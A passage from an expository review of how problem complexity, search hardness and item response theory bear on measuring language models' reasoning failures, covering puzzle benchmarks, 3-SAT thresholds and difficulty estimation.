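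Claude's accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate per move would predict. A constant rate that gave 97 percent success with five disks would give 78 percent with eight, but by then Claude's accuracy had collapsed. Its error rate per move must therefore have been higher on the larger puzzles. The position of the first error also suggests this. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50, only a little beyond the 31 moves that Claude could complete almost perfectly with five.

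However, the position of the first error didn't follow a simple pattern. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. Shojaee and colleagues take this as evidence that models apply their methods inconsistently across puzzle sizes. Some of the inconsistency could be chance, because the position of the first error varies a lot between attempts and each level had only 25.

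### The objections

The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* responds to the main criticisms of the original, including that models ran out of tokens. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, which is over the limit. The prompt also told models to list every move whenever they considered a solution in their reasoning, so even a 12-disk solution might not fit. Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the token limit doesn't explain the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks, where a solution takes 1,000 to 3,000 tokens.

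Other critics blamed randomness. Models normally pick each token by a weighted random draw, so a long list of moves has many chances to go wrong. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so it always picked the most probable token. Its accuracy on Tower of Hanoi then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

The objection about River Crossing was more damaging. Six or more pairs cannot cross under these rules in a boat that holds three people, yet the original experiment included such puzzles. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, explaining that the puzzle changes qualitatively at six because it then needs a boat that holds four. The failures at three pairs are still valid evidence, and they are the basis for the comparison with Tower of Hanoi.

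The paper claimed that models did no better when the prompt contained an algorithm for the puzzle. Critics replied that models already know the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, so repeating it adds nothing. Shojaee and colleagues then ran the same test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping is a brute-force search, which tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. Carrying it out by hand can take far more work than writing down a 24-move solution. The Checker Jumping result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can follow prescribed steps.

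Finally, critics asked why the models weren't allowed to use tools, since a model that can run code could solve any of these puzzles with a short program. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test reasoning, not obtain solutions, and compare the restriction to a mathematics exam that doesn't allow software. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but when predicting failures in practice, the thresholds apply only to models working without tools.

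The conference version of *The Illusion of Thinking* kept the main conclusions and added another pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

### The same puzzles with newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated three of the four puzzles and added six tasks: Boolean satisfiability, cryptarithmetic (sums in which letters stand for digits), graph colouring, water jugs, sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet again, along with GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus. Accuracy was high on small instances and then dropped, often by more than 50 percent, at a level of complexity that depended on the task. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. A model that improved on one kind of puzzle did not necessarily improve on others, which fits the gap between Tower of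 Hanoi and River Crossing.

The rules of Checker Jumping allow a checker to jump only over a checker of the other colour, but the checking program only verifies that the space in between is occupied. It would therefore accept some illegal solutions, so results on that puzzle may be too high.

Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the level at which accuracy falls fastest. Every declining curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that the decline was abrupt. The threshold also depends on the units. For the invented model above, which has an even chance of completing 100 moves without an error, accuracy falls fastest between seven and eight disks. If one plots the same results against the number of moves, accuracy falls fastest at the first move.

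They propose that a model that truly reasons should decline gradually, while one that relies on pattern matching should collapse. But they point out that a constant error rate per move would produce a sharp collapse on Tower of Hanoi, so a model could follow the right algorithm with occasional slips and still fail their test.

### Raising one setting at a time

Adding a disk to Tower of Hanoi means more moves in the solution, more objects for the model to track and a longer answer. Any of these could be why the model fails more often. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) generates logic puzzles in ordinary language, with separate controls for the length of the task, its intrinsic difficulty and the ratio of distracting statements to relevant ones. The three settings come from cognitive load theory, which describes how a task's demands use up a learner's mental capacity.

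Across 22 reasoning models, length was a dominant constraint, and models differed in how well they tolerated intrinsic difficulty. The response to distractors was U-shaped, with accuracy lowest at a middling ratio and higher towards either end. Rank correlation would largely miss such an effect because it measures how steadily accuracy rises or falls, so a count can strongly affect accuracy and still show little correlation with it.

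*RELIC* gives a model a string and a grammar, which is a list of rewriting rules, and the model has to say whether the grammar generates the string. The experiments vary the size of the grammar and the length of the string. In one small example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and the symbols C, D, E and F become the words t43, t51, t66 and t72. This grammar generates "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". In a large grammar, each symbol can have many expansions, so the model has to search among ways of splitting the string.

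Petty and colleagues generated 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules that expand a symbol into two others. For each grammar, they generated strings of 1 to 50 words, aiming for ten valid and ten invalid strings of each length. They tested four of the eight models on a smaller sample to save money. They ran OpenAI's models in April and May 2025, though the paper appeared in July 2026.

| Model | Accuracy, averaged over valid and invalid strings (%) |
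|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9 |

Several models did well on small grammars, but near 500 rules all scored at or below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell quickly as strings grew longer, most sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 words.

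The result again depended on what was counted. For o3, accuracy correlated at −0.40 with the logarithm of the number of expansion rules, but only at −0.06 with the logarithm of the number of different words. In a regression that included both settings, a tenfold increase in expansion rules lowered o3's accuracy by about 24 percentage points. String length had no clear effect on o3 in a grammar of average size, and for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 longer strings were associated with higher accuracy. These string-length results seem to conflict with the falling curves.

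A likely reason is that the models' tendency to answer yes or no changed with length. GPT-4.1 nano accepted nearly every 50-word string, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings of any length. A model that rejects every string is right about all the invalid ones, however complex they are. So in a yes-or-no test, whether the correct answer is yes or no can affect success on an item as much as the item's complexity does. The puzzles with long lists of moves don't have this problem, because a guess is almost never right.

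Petty and colleagues also measured how much the models wrote as they worked. Standard methods for this task take time proportional to the size of the grammar and the cube of the string's length, so a model that used one should write far more for longer strings. Instead, output peaked for strings of roughly 4 to 12 words, depending on the model, and then declined. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. By its classifications, the models switched from working through the rules to guessing at about the string length where their output peaked. These classifications agreed with human judges on 83 percent of a sample of 62. The hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini probably changed in the same way, since their output also rose and then fell as strings got longer.

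In *RELIC*, Petty and colleagues also grouped grammars of similar size and strings of similar length, and found that different models mostly did poorly on the same items within those groups. Something other than size or length was making those items hard for many models. Empirical difficulty estimated from a response matrix could capture that factor, while these counts could not. However, some of the agreement may only reflect shared response biases. GPT-4.1 nano and mini, which both tended to answer yes, agreed with each other much more than with the other models.

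### Combining counts into one score

One response to the weakness of single counts is to add several together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions* (a different team from that of *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*), did this for logic problems. Each problem consists of some premises and a statement, and the model must answer true, false or uncertain. They translated every problem into formal logic, counted the logical operators and the steps of reasoning, and gave each a weight:

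| Element | Weight |
|---|---|
| "And", "or" | 1 |
| "All", "some" | 2 |
| "Not" | 2 |
| Each step of reasoning | 2 |
| "If", "if and only if" | 3 |
| "Either … or …, but not both" | 3.5 |

The score is the square root of the weighted sum. Suppose the premises are "If Ann is tall, she is either a dancer or a singer, but not both" and "Ann is tall and a dancer", and the statement is "Ann is a singer". The problem has one "if", one exclusive "or", one "and" and two steps of reasoning. The weighted sum is 3 + 3.5 + 1 + 4 = 11.5, so the score is about 3.4.

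This score is only partly formal, because Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations on a separate set of problems and keeping the one that correlated best with models' accuracy. Using separate problems limits the circularity, but the weights still reflect how those models fail, so they might need refitting for models that fail differently.

The score's correlation with accuracy was −0.399, only slightly stronger than the −0.370 from counting reasoning steps alone. Without the square root, it was −0.391. These correlations presumably describe single problems, since accuracy averaged over groups of problems follows the score much more closely. The table shows this for 7 of the 16 models, with the problems sorted into nine levels by score. Guessing would give 33 percent accuracy.

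| Accuracy (%) at level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95 | 91 | 87 | 83 | 70 | 70 | 59 | 54 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95 | 86 | 87 | 78 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 95 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 70 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97 | 94 | 89 | 85 | 69 | 54 | 50 | 51 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97 | 84 | 72 | 63 | 50 | 40 | 34 | 37 | 33 |
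| Qwen2.5-7B | 95 | 85 | 75 | 60 | 54 | 37 | 39 | 37 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 55 | 46 | 40 | 43 | 38 | 35 | 35 | 32 | 33 |

For GPT-4.1 mini, level and accuracy have a rank correlation of −0.98, so accuracy almost always falls as the level rises. The score therefore reliably predicts a model's accuracy on a large batch of problems at a given level, but it predicts much less reliably whether the model will solve a particular one.

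The figures don't really support Zhang and colleagues' description of the decline as a phase transition, like water freezing. GPT-4.1 mini never loses more than 13 points from one level to the next, and most of the other models decline over much of the range. The largest single drop for any of the 16 models is 25 points, for Qwen3-14B between levels 6 and 7. Zhang and colleagues also say that accuracy falls to chance, but GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek V3.1 are still well above chance at level 9.

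More usefully, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the score only measures problem length. Problems with more premises usually contain more operators, so they compared problems with similar numbers of premises. Among problems with 1 to 5 premises, accuracy fell from 96.8 percent for the lowest scores to 85.4 percent for the highest. Among problems with 14 to 17 premises, it fell from 77.8 to 49.6 percent. The number of premises seems to matter little once the score is known. The short problems with the highest scores (4.4 to 5.4) and the long problems with the lowest (5.1 to 6.3) differed in accuracy by only about 8 percentage points, although the long ones had at least nine more premises.

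This rules out the number of premises as the main explanation. It doesn't show which part of the score is responsible, because the number of reasoning steps wasn't held fixed. Fixing the number of steps as well would show whether the operators contribute.

### Whether the threshold moves

A threshold measured on one model poorly predicts the threshold for another. Gemma 3 1B scored below 60 percent at the lowest level of the logic problems, whereas GPT-4.1 mini stayed above 60 percent through level 6. Zhang and colleagues accept that researchers have to measure the critical levels separately for each model.

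Larger models didn't always solve more problems. Qwen2.5-14B solved 70.2 percent overall, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 68.3 percent. Newer models didn't always maintain their accuracy to a higher level, either. The last level at which a model still solved at least 60 percent of the problems was level 4 for both the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of its successor, Qwen3. For the 14-billion versions, it rose from level 5 to level 6. Between the 32-billion Qwen2.5 and the 30-billion Qwen3, it fell from level 5 to level 3.

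These comparisons may understate what Qwen3 can do. Zhang and colleagues ran the open models in compressed 4-bit form, and the longest answers in their analysis of response length had only about 415 tokens, so the models apparently did little extended reasoning. Even writing out short reasoning before answering raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.6 to 75.5 percent on low-complexity problems, but only from 38.6 to 39.4 percent on high-complexity ones. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, long reasoning moved the point of collapse to larger puzzles but didn't remove it.

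None of these experiments includes a model released in 2026. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, still had thresholds on the nine tasks of Utsho and colleagues, but it would be a mistake to apply those thresholds to later models.

A single model's threshold can change with the sampling method. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed on Blocks World at four blocks, a puzzle that takes seven moves. With ordinary random sampling, it solved 44.1 percent of its attempts at four blocks and didn't collapse until 30 blocks.

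## Experiments that vary how much search a problem needs

Adding disks to a puzzle or premises to an argument usually gives a solver both more steps and more chances to guess wrong, so experiments that do this can't show which of the two makes models fail. To test search hardness separately, researchers need problems of the same size that take different amounts of trial and backtracking, and they usually get them from random 3-SAT.

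A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives. With three switches A, B and C, a formula might have these four clauses:

- A is on, or B is on, or C is on.
- A is off, or B is on, or C is on.
- A is on, or B is off, or C is on.
- A is on, or B is on, or C is off.

The solver has to find a setting of the switches that makes at least one alternative true in every clause, or report that none exists. The first clause rules out the setting with all three switches off, and each of the other three rules out a different setting with exactly one switch on. That leaves the four settings with at least two switches on, so the formula is satisfiable. Four more clauses, one ruling out each remaining setting, would make it unsatisfiable.

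With more variables, each clause still rules out an eighth of all settings, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m satisfying settings on average. For ten variables, this average is 269 with 10 clauses, 3.3 with 43 and 0.0004 with 110. Large random formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable when the ratio of clauses to variables passes about 4.27. The average isn't enough to locate this threshold exactly, because formulas that have any satisfying settings tend to have a great many. With 75 variables and 320 clauses, the average is about 10,000, yet roughly half of such formulas have no satisfying settings.

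Solvers work hardest near the threshold. Well below it, so many settings work that a wrong guess rarely rules them all out. Well above it, there are so many clauses that a wrong guess quickly leads to a contradiction. Near the threshold, few or no settings work, and the solver may have to make many more guesses before it discovers that an early one was wrong. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) attributes hardness to the ratio rather than the size. This is true for a fixed number of variables, although formulas near the threshold still take more work when they have more variables. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) found a similar threshold for random sets of ordinary sentences, which are about equally likely to be consistent or inconsistent only in a narrow band of the ratio of sentences to nouns.

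With 75 variables, raising the ratio from 3.5 to 5.5 lengthens the formula from about 260 clauses to about 410. A model's accuracy should fall steadily over this range if its failures depend on length, but dip near a ratio of 4.27 and then recover if they depend on search.

### Models on either side of the threshold

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, looked for this dip with about 5,000 random formulas of up to 10 variables and 110 clauses. They presented most of the formulas as menus, with a dish for each variable and a guest for each clause. For example, Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, so Jay is happy with any order that includes nachos or ratatouille or leaves out pie. The model had to find an order that suited everyone, or return empty lists if there was none.

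All the models did well at low and high ratios and worse in between. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 fell to about 10 percent accuracy near the threshold, and worked examples in the prompt didn't help there. DeepSeek R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, also did worse near the threshold, but it was still more accurate there than the other models were on easy formulas.

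The dip could appear even if the other four models weren't searching. With ten variables and ten clauses, a random guess succeeds about a quarter of the time. At high ratios, a model can succeed by returning empty lists whenever there are many guests, as Hazra and colleagues suggest. They also found that these models did better when a larger share of all settings satisfied the formula, both near the threshold and away from it, as one would expect if the models were partly guessing.

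R1's accuracy hardly depended on this share. It wrote more reasoning near the threshold. It tried values, followed the consequences and backtracked after contradictions, but it still made mistakes, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses, treating a variable as set after backtracking had cleared it, or stopping before it had tried every branch. R1 was also nearly perfect on 2-SAT, where each clause has two alternatives and a solver can find the answer quickly without open-ended search. The other models' accuracy dipped around the 2-SAT threshold, at one clause per variable. So the best evidence that search itself causes failures comes from R1, which had trouble near the 3-SAT threshold but not near the 2-SAT threshold.

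Hazra and colleagues conclude that inherent hardness explains models' failures better than size or depth alone. The longest formulas were not the hardest, which is evidence against length as the main cause of failure. But ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, so the results provide little evidence about larger searches.

In an earlier version of the study, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), Hazra, Venturato and colleagues found that only GPT-4's performance recovered at high ratios, while the other models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, continued to do badly. They concluded that language models were incapable of true reasoning, but a year later they wrote that R1 showed signs of having learned to reason.

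### Why accuracy can mislead

When a model only has to classify formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, its accuracy near the threshold is even harder to interpret, because the share of satisfiable formulas changes with the amount of search. The table shows three invented models, assuming that all formulas are satisfiable at a ratio of 3, half at 4.27 and none at 6.

| Model | Accuracy at 3 (%) | Accuracy at 4.27 (%) | Accuracy at 6 (%) |
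|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "satisfiable" | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Answers "unsatisfiable" if the ratio is above 4.27 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Solves 80, 20 and 60 percent of formulas, and answers "satisfiable" to the rest | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The first model does no reasoning, but its reasoning appears to collapse at the threshold. The second only counts clauses and variables, which is enough to produce a perfect easy-hard-easy curve. Formulas near the threshold are in fact hardest for the third model, but its bias toward answering "satisfiable" hides the recovery past the threshold.

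Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), a separate team from the two Zhang-led ones above, found in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* that most real models resemble the first row. They gave models formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models were right nearly every time at 3.5 and almost never at 5 or above. GPT-5 and o1 did much better at the high ratios. Only GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" steadily less often as the ratio rose, though this decline was much more gradual than the decline in the share of formulas that were actually satisfiable.

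To remove this bias, Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs by making a single edit that turned an unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable one. They first tried reversing one alternative in a clause, such as changing "A is on" to "A is off". If that failed, they tried replacing one variable with another, and then deleting a clause. They checked the result with MiniSat, a conventional solver. The two formulas in a pair are almost identical in length and ratio, so neither property reveals which formula is satisfiable.

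A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives an accuracy of 50 percent but a pair score of zero, and flipping a coin for each formula gives a pair score of 25 percent on average. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 50 percent, and pair scores were often below 20 percent. GPT-5 got 79 percent of pairs right with 25 variables and 35 percent with 50, but only about a fifth of its runs with 50 variables finished within the time limit.

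These pairs remove the problem of uneven answers, but they don't test whether models fail more near the threshold. Nearly all of them have ratios between 3.5 and 4, while the number of variables varies. GPT-5's decline from 25 to 50 variables could therefore come from longer formulas, more search or both. Testing for a dip would require matched pairs on both sides of the threshold.

The comparison with 2-SAT is more informative about search. GPT-5 still reliably classified pairs of 2-SAT formulas with 50 variables, so the number of variables can't explain its trouble with 3-SAT. The number of clauses might explain it, since a 2-SAT formula needs far fewer clauses per variable to become unsatisfiable.

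The formulas became harder still when Zhang and colleagues converted them into vertex cover problems, where the solver must choose a limited number of points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. GPT-5's pair score with 25 variables fell from 79 to about 27 percent. The logical question is the same after conversion, but there is much more to keep track of. The standard translation creates two points per variable and three per clause, so 25 variables and 100 clauses become 350 points.

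*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) instead fixed the number of clauses and varied how they fit together, using several families of formulas. At 50 clauses, the families built around cycles of implications or groups of equivalent variables were the hardest for models on average, so clause count alone can't predict their failures. Models that answered "satisfiable" also had to give a satisfying assignment, so guessing wasn't enough.

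But matching one count can leave others uncontrolled. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) points out that on random formulas the amount of search required changes with the ratio, so varying the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of search. It also describes an experiment by Jiang and Cai that matched the number of clauses across families of unsatisfiable formulas, but not the number of variables, the length of the input or the number of alternatives per clause. The families differed substantially in difficulty, and any of these unmatched properties might have contributed.

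### Search in grid puzzles

The ZebraLogic puzzles allow a similar comparison because Lin and colleagues graded them both by number of candidate grids and by the average number of conflicts in the Z3 solver's search. Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than 10^7 candidate grids or 20 conflicts. Increasing model size helped mainly on small puzzles. In the group with the fewest candidate grids, Llama 3.1 solved 39.4 percent with 8 billion parameters and 81.3 percent with 405 billion. For puzzles with 10^6 to 10^10 candidate grids, the 405-billion-parameter version solved 1.5 percent.

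OpenAI's o1-preview seemed to adjust its effort to how much search a puzzle needed. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, it wrote about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict. Beyond 30 conflicts, the number of tokens levelled off. It also tended to write more when it got a puzzle wrong.

However, larger grids usually have both more candidates and more conflicts, and Lin and colleagues plotted accuracy against each measure separately. Their results therefore don't show whether conflicts predict failure among puzzles of the same size. The set has 40 puzzles of each of 25 sizes, so anyone with the results for individual puzzles could check this by comparing puzzles of a single size, such as five-by-five.

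Giving GPT-4o 128 attempts per puzzle instead of one helped less on the largest puzzles. For puzzles with 10^3 to 10^6 candidate grids, the share it solved at least once rose from 19.6 to 92.9 percent. For those with the most candidate grids, the share rose only from 0.5 to 7 percent.

A more direct way to test the role of search is to have a program do the searching. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, had GPT-4o translate ZebraLogic puzzles into Python code for a constraint solver. With one worked example of the translation, GPT-4o solved 62.1 percent of the hard puzzles, compared with 8.9 percent when it reasoned in words. CodeLlama-13B, a much smaller model, solved 20 percent the same way. GPT-4o did better in words on EntailmentBank, whose questions need little search but depend on unstated facts. It scored 81.8 percent in words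 and 27.4 percent when it had to write its reasoning as code in the logic language Prolog.

This suggests that understanding the clues wasn't GPT-4o's main problem with the hard grid puzzles. But it doesn't show that search was the main problem, because the solver also makes all the easy deductions, and a large puzzle could require many of them.

### Four measures on the same items

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) compares several formal measures on the same items. Each item is a problem with a missing fact, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it, or say that no question is needed. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many are left. The right question is how many eggs Janet had at first.

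Li and colleagues calculated four measures. The first two are the number of variables and the number of constraints. The egg problem has three variables (eggs at first, eggs eaten and eggs left) and one constraint (the subtraction that connects them). The third is search depth, the number of levels a solver has to go back from the unknown answer to the missing fact, which is one in this problem. The fourth is the expected number of guesses a solver would need if it tried the options at random without repeating any. The egg problem has three options, one of which is that no question is needed. Only one option is right, so the solver needs two guesses on average.

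The items come from four domains: logic rules about an imaginary person (Logic-Q), stacking blocks (Planning-Q), school mathematics word problems (GSM-Q) and the same kind of mathematics written as equations (GSME-Q). The table gives the range of Spearman correlations between each measure and accuracy across ten combinations of model and prompt. The models were o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A negative value means that models did worse as the measure rose.

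| Domain | Variables | Constraints | Search depth | Expected guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-Q | −0.27 to −0.11 | −0.24 to −0.11 | −0.28 to −0.15 | −0.41 to −0.16 |
| Planning-Q | −0.14 to 0.00 | −0.14 to 0.00 (blocks) | −0.11 to 0.10 | −0.56 to −0.12 |
| GSME-Q | −0.31 to −0.09 | −0.34 to 0.04 | −0.27 to −0.05 | −0.31 to −0.09 |
| GSM-Q | −0.19 to −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.00 | −0.19 to −0.02 |

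For Planning-Q, the second column uses the number of blocks instead of constraints.

In Logic-Q, all four measures had weak to moderate correlations with failure. In Planning-Q, the correlations with depth and size fell almost to zero, while expected guesses still had a correlation of −0.54 for o1-preview and as much as −0.56 for Claude. In GSM-Q, depth had almost no correlation with accuracy for any model, and the other measures were weakly correlated at best.

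High accuracy limits how strong these correlations can be. If each answer is either right or wrong and a model's accuracy is a, the strongest possible correlation is about √(3a(1 − a)), ignoring ties. This is 0.87 for a model that gets half the items right and 0.24 for one that gets 98 percent right. On GSME-Q, o1-preview got 148 of 151 items right, and its correlations of −0.21 to −0.24 are about as strong as they could be. Its three errors must have been on some of the largest and deepest problems. High accuracy doesn't explain the missing correlations elsewhere. On Planning-Q, o1-preview's accuracy was 42 percent, which allows a correlation of up to 0.86, but its correlation with depth was 0.01.

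Li and colleagues ran a breadth-first search, which tries all the short routes before any longer ones, on Planning-Q. It solved 27.2 percent of the problems when stopped at depth 5 and 93.9 percent when stopped at depth 10. The depth a problem requires largely determines whether this program fails on it, but it did not help predict which problems the language models would fail.

Li and colleagues suggest that some models may have guessed at random on Planning-Q or checked options one at a time. Pure guessing is unlikely for o1-preview. An item with the average 46 variables and 18.5 expected guesses has only one or two right options, so a random guess would succeed about 3 percent of the time. Unlike the other measures, expected guesses depends on how many options are right. An item with more right options is easier to get right by luck or partial reasoning, much like a 3-SAT formula with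 more satisfying settings.

### How quickly the results go out of date

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones can solve problems that take far more search. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) tested general language models on three sets of puzzles in April and October 2026, to compare them with a small network they had trained for such puzzles. Sudoku-Extreme consists of very hard nine-by-nine sudokus. Snowflake puzzles are a sudoku variant on joined hexagons, each with six cells to fill with the numbers 1 to 6. Maze-Hard consists of 30-by-30 mazes in which the solver has to find a shortest path.

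| Model | Date | Sudoku-Extreme (%) | Snowflake (%) | Maze-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 54 | 100 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 68 | 100 | 26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | October 2026 | 44 | 96 | 12 |

The April results gave no reason to expect that models would solve around half of Sudoku-Extreme six months later, but better models may not explain all of the change. The Snowflake puzzles came from different generators. The April set had one fixed layout for each size and included puzzles with extra numbers filled in. The October puzzles had varied layouts and no unnecessary numbers, and the simplest sudoku techniques weren't enough to solve them. The October set was therefore probably harder overall, which makes the rise from 0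 to nearly 100 percent more striking but also harder to interpret. It is odd that three strong models failed all 200 April puzzles when some had extra numbers filled in, so the test conditions may have contributed. Davis and colleagues specify the reasoning effort, token limit and time limit only for October.

Sample sizes also differed, with 200 puzzles per set in April and 50 in October. With 50 puzzles, the gap between 54 and 68 percent on Sudoku-Extreme could easily be due to chance.

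The October models wrote 8 to 13 times as many tokens for a Sudoku-Extreme puzzle as for a Snowflake puzzle. A sudoku has 81 cells and the largest Snowflake puzzle in the study has 60, so size alone probably does not explain the difference.

The October failures include unfinished answers as well as wrong ones. Davis and colleagues limited each answer to 100,000 tokens and one hour, and counted a puzzle as unsolved if the model reached either limit or the provider returned an error. On Sudoku-Extreme, Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens on 14 of the 50 puzzles, while GPT-6 Astra had 6 provider errors and GPT-6.1 Sol had 11. Excluding these puzzles would raise their scores to 75, 77 and 56 percent, respectively. Those scores are probably too high, because a model is more likely to run out of tokens on a hard puzzle, and some provider errors came only after long runs.

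On Maze-Hard, each model returned an unnecessarily long path for 14 to 21 of the 50 mazes. For another 16 to 18, it returned a malformed grid, almost always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. A measure of how much search a maze needs would not predict these malformed grids.

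## Estimating difficulty from the answers of many models

A response matrix records failures whatever their cause, even when a model gets a maze wrong because one row is a character short. Item response theory turns that record into a difficulty for each item. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter model. It gives each language model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

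P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

An item's difficulty, b, is the ability, θ, at which a model has an even chance of solving it. Suppose two logic puzzles have the same number of candidate grids, but one has b = −0.5 and the other has b = 1.5. A language model with θ = 0.5 has a 0.73 chance of solving the first and a 0.27 chance of solving the second. A stronger model with θ = 3 has chances of 0.97 and 0.82.

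For both models, the odds of solving the first puzzle are about 7.4 times the odds of solving the second. The main attraction of the Rasch formula is that, if it is correct, the gap in difficulty between two items is the same whichever models one uses to measure it, so difficulties measured on old models would also apply to new ones.

### Discrimination and guessing

Under the Rasch formula, ability matters equally for every item. The two-parameter model instead multiplies the gap θ − b by the item's discrimination, a. For the language model with θ = 0.5, the chances of 0.73 and 0.27 become 0.88 and 0.12 if both puzzles have a = 2, and 0.62 and 0.38 if both have a = 0.5.

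*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from real benchmarks. A word problem about the price of gelato in lire and dollars had a discrimination of 2.62. A question about what a girl in her yard does next, where one option has her cleaning leaves off the lawn with a squeegee, had a discrimination of 0.004, meaning that strong models were hardly more likely than weak ones to get it right.

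When items differ in discrimination, b alone does not determine which one a model is more likely to fail. Suppose item X has a = 2 and b = 0.5, and item Y has a = 0.5 and b = 0. A weak model with θ = −2 has a 0.27 chance of answering Y correctly and less than a 0.01 chance on X. But a strong model with θ = 3 is more likely to fail Y, even though Y has the lower difficulty, because its chance of answering correctly is 0.82 on Y and 0.99 on X.

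The three-parameter model adds a guessing rate, c, below which the chance of success never falls: P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). With four answer options and c = 0.25, a 0.27 chance of success without guessing becomes 0.45. The four-parameter model adds a ceiling, d, for items that even very strong language models sometimes get wrong.

### Fitting the numbers

Suppose three models have abilities of 1, 0 and −1, and only the first solves a certain item. The best-fitting Rasch difficulty, b, is the one at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number, which is 1. At b = 0.8, the models' chances of solving the item are 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14, which add up to 1, so the estimated difficulty is 0.8.

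The models' abilities aren't known in advance either. One can start with rough ability estimates based on each model's share of correct answers, use them to estimate the difficulties, use those to improve the ability estimates, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much. Most software estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable.

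The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the answers can't determine which version is right. In the two-parameter model, doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses a common solution, pulling the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A difficulty of 1.5 then means 1.5 standard deviations above the average model in that study. The same item will get a lower difficulty in a study with stronger models.

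An item that every model fails has no best-fitting difficulty. The chance that all three models in the example fail is 0.82 if b = 3 and 0.97 if b = 5, and it keeps rising towards 1 as b increases. The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible before seeing any answers. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most plausible value for this item is about 0.9. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 1.9. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior, and it is the same for every item that all the models failed. Land and Bikel instead removed the 8 percent of items on which all their generative models gave the same answer. Most of these were items that every model got right.

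Priors also help when there are few test-takers. A school test may have thousands of them, but a benchmark often has only a few dozen models answering thousands of items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a large number for this field. They split the models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first. On one benchmark, these items kept only 28 percent of their discrimination in the second half when fitted without priors, and 68 percent when fitted with them.

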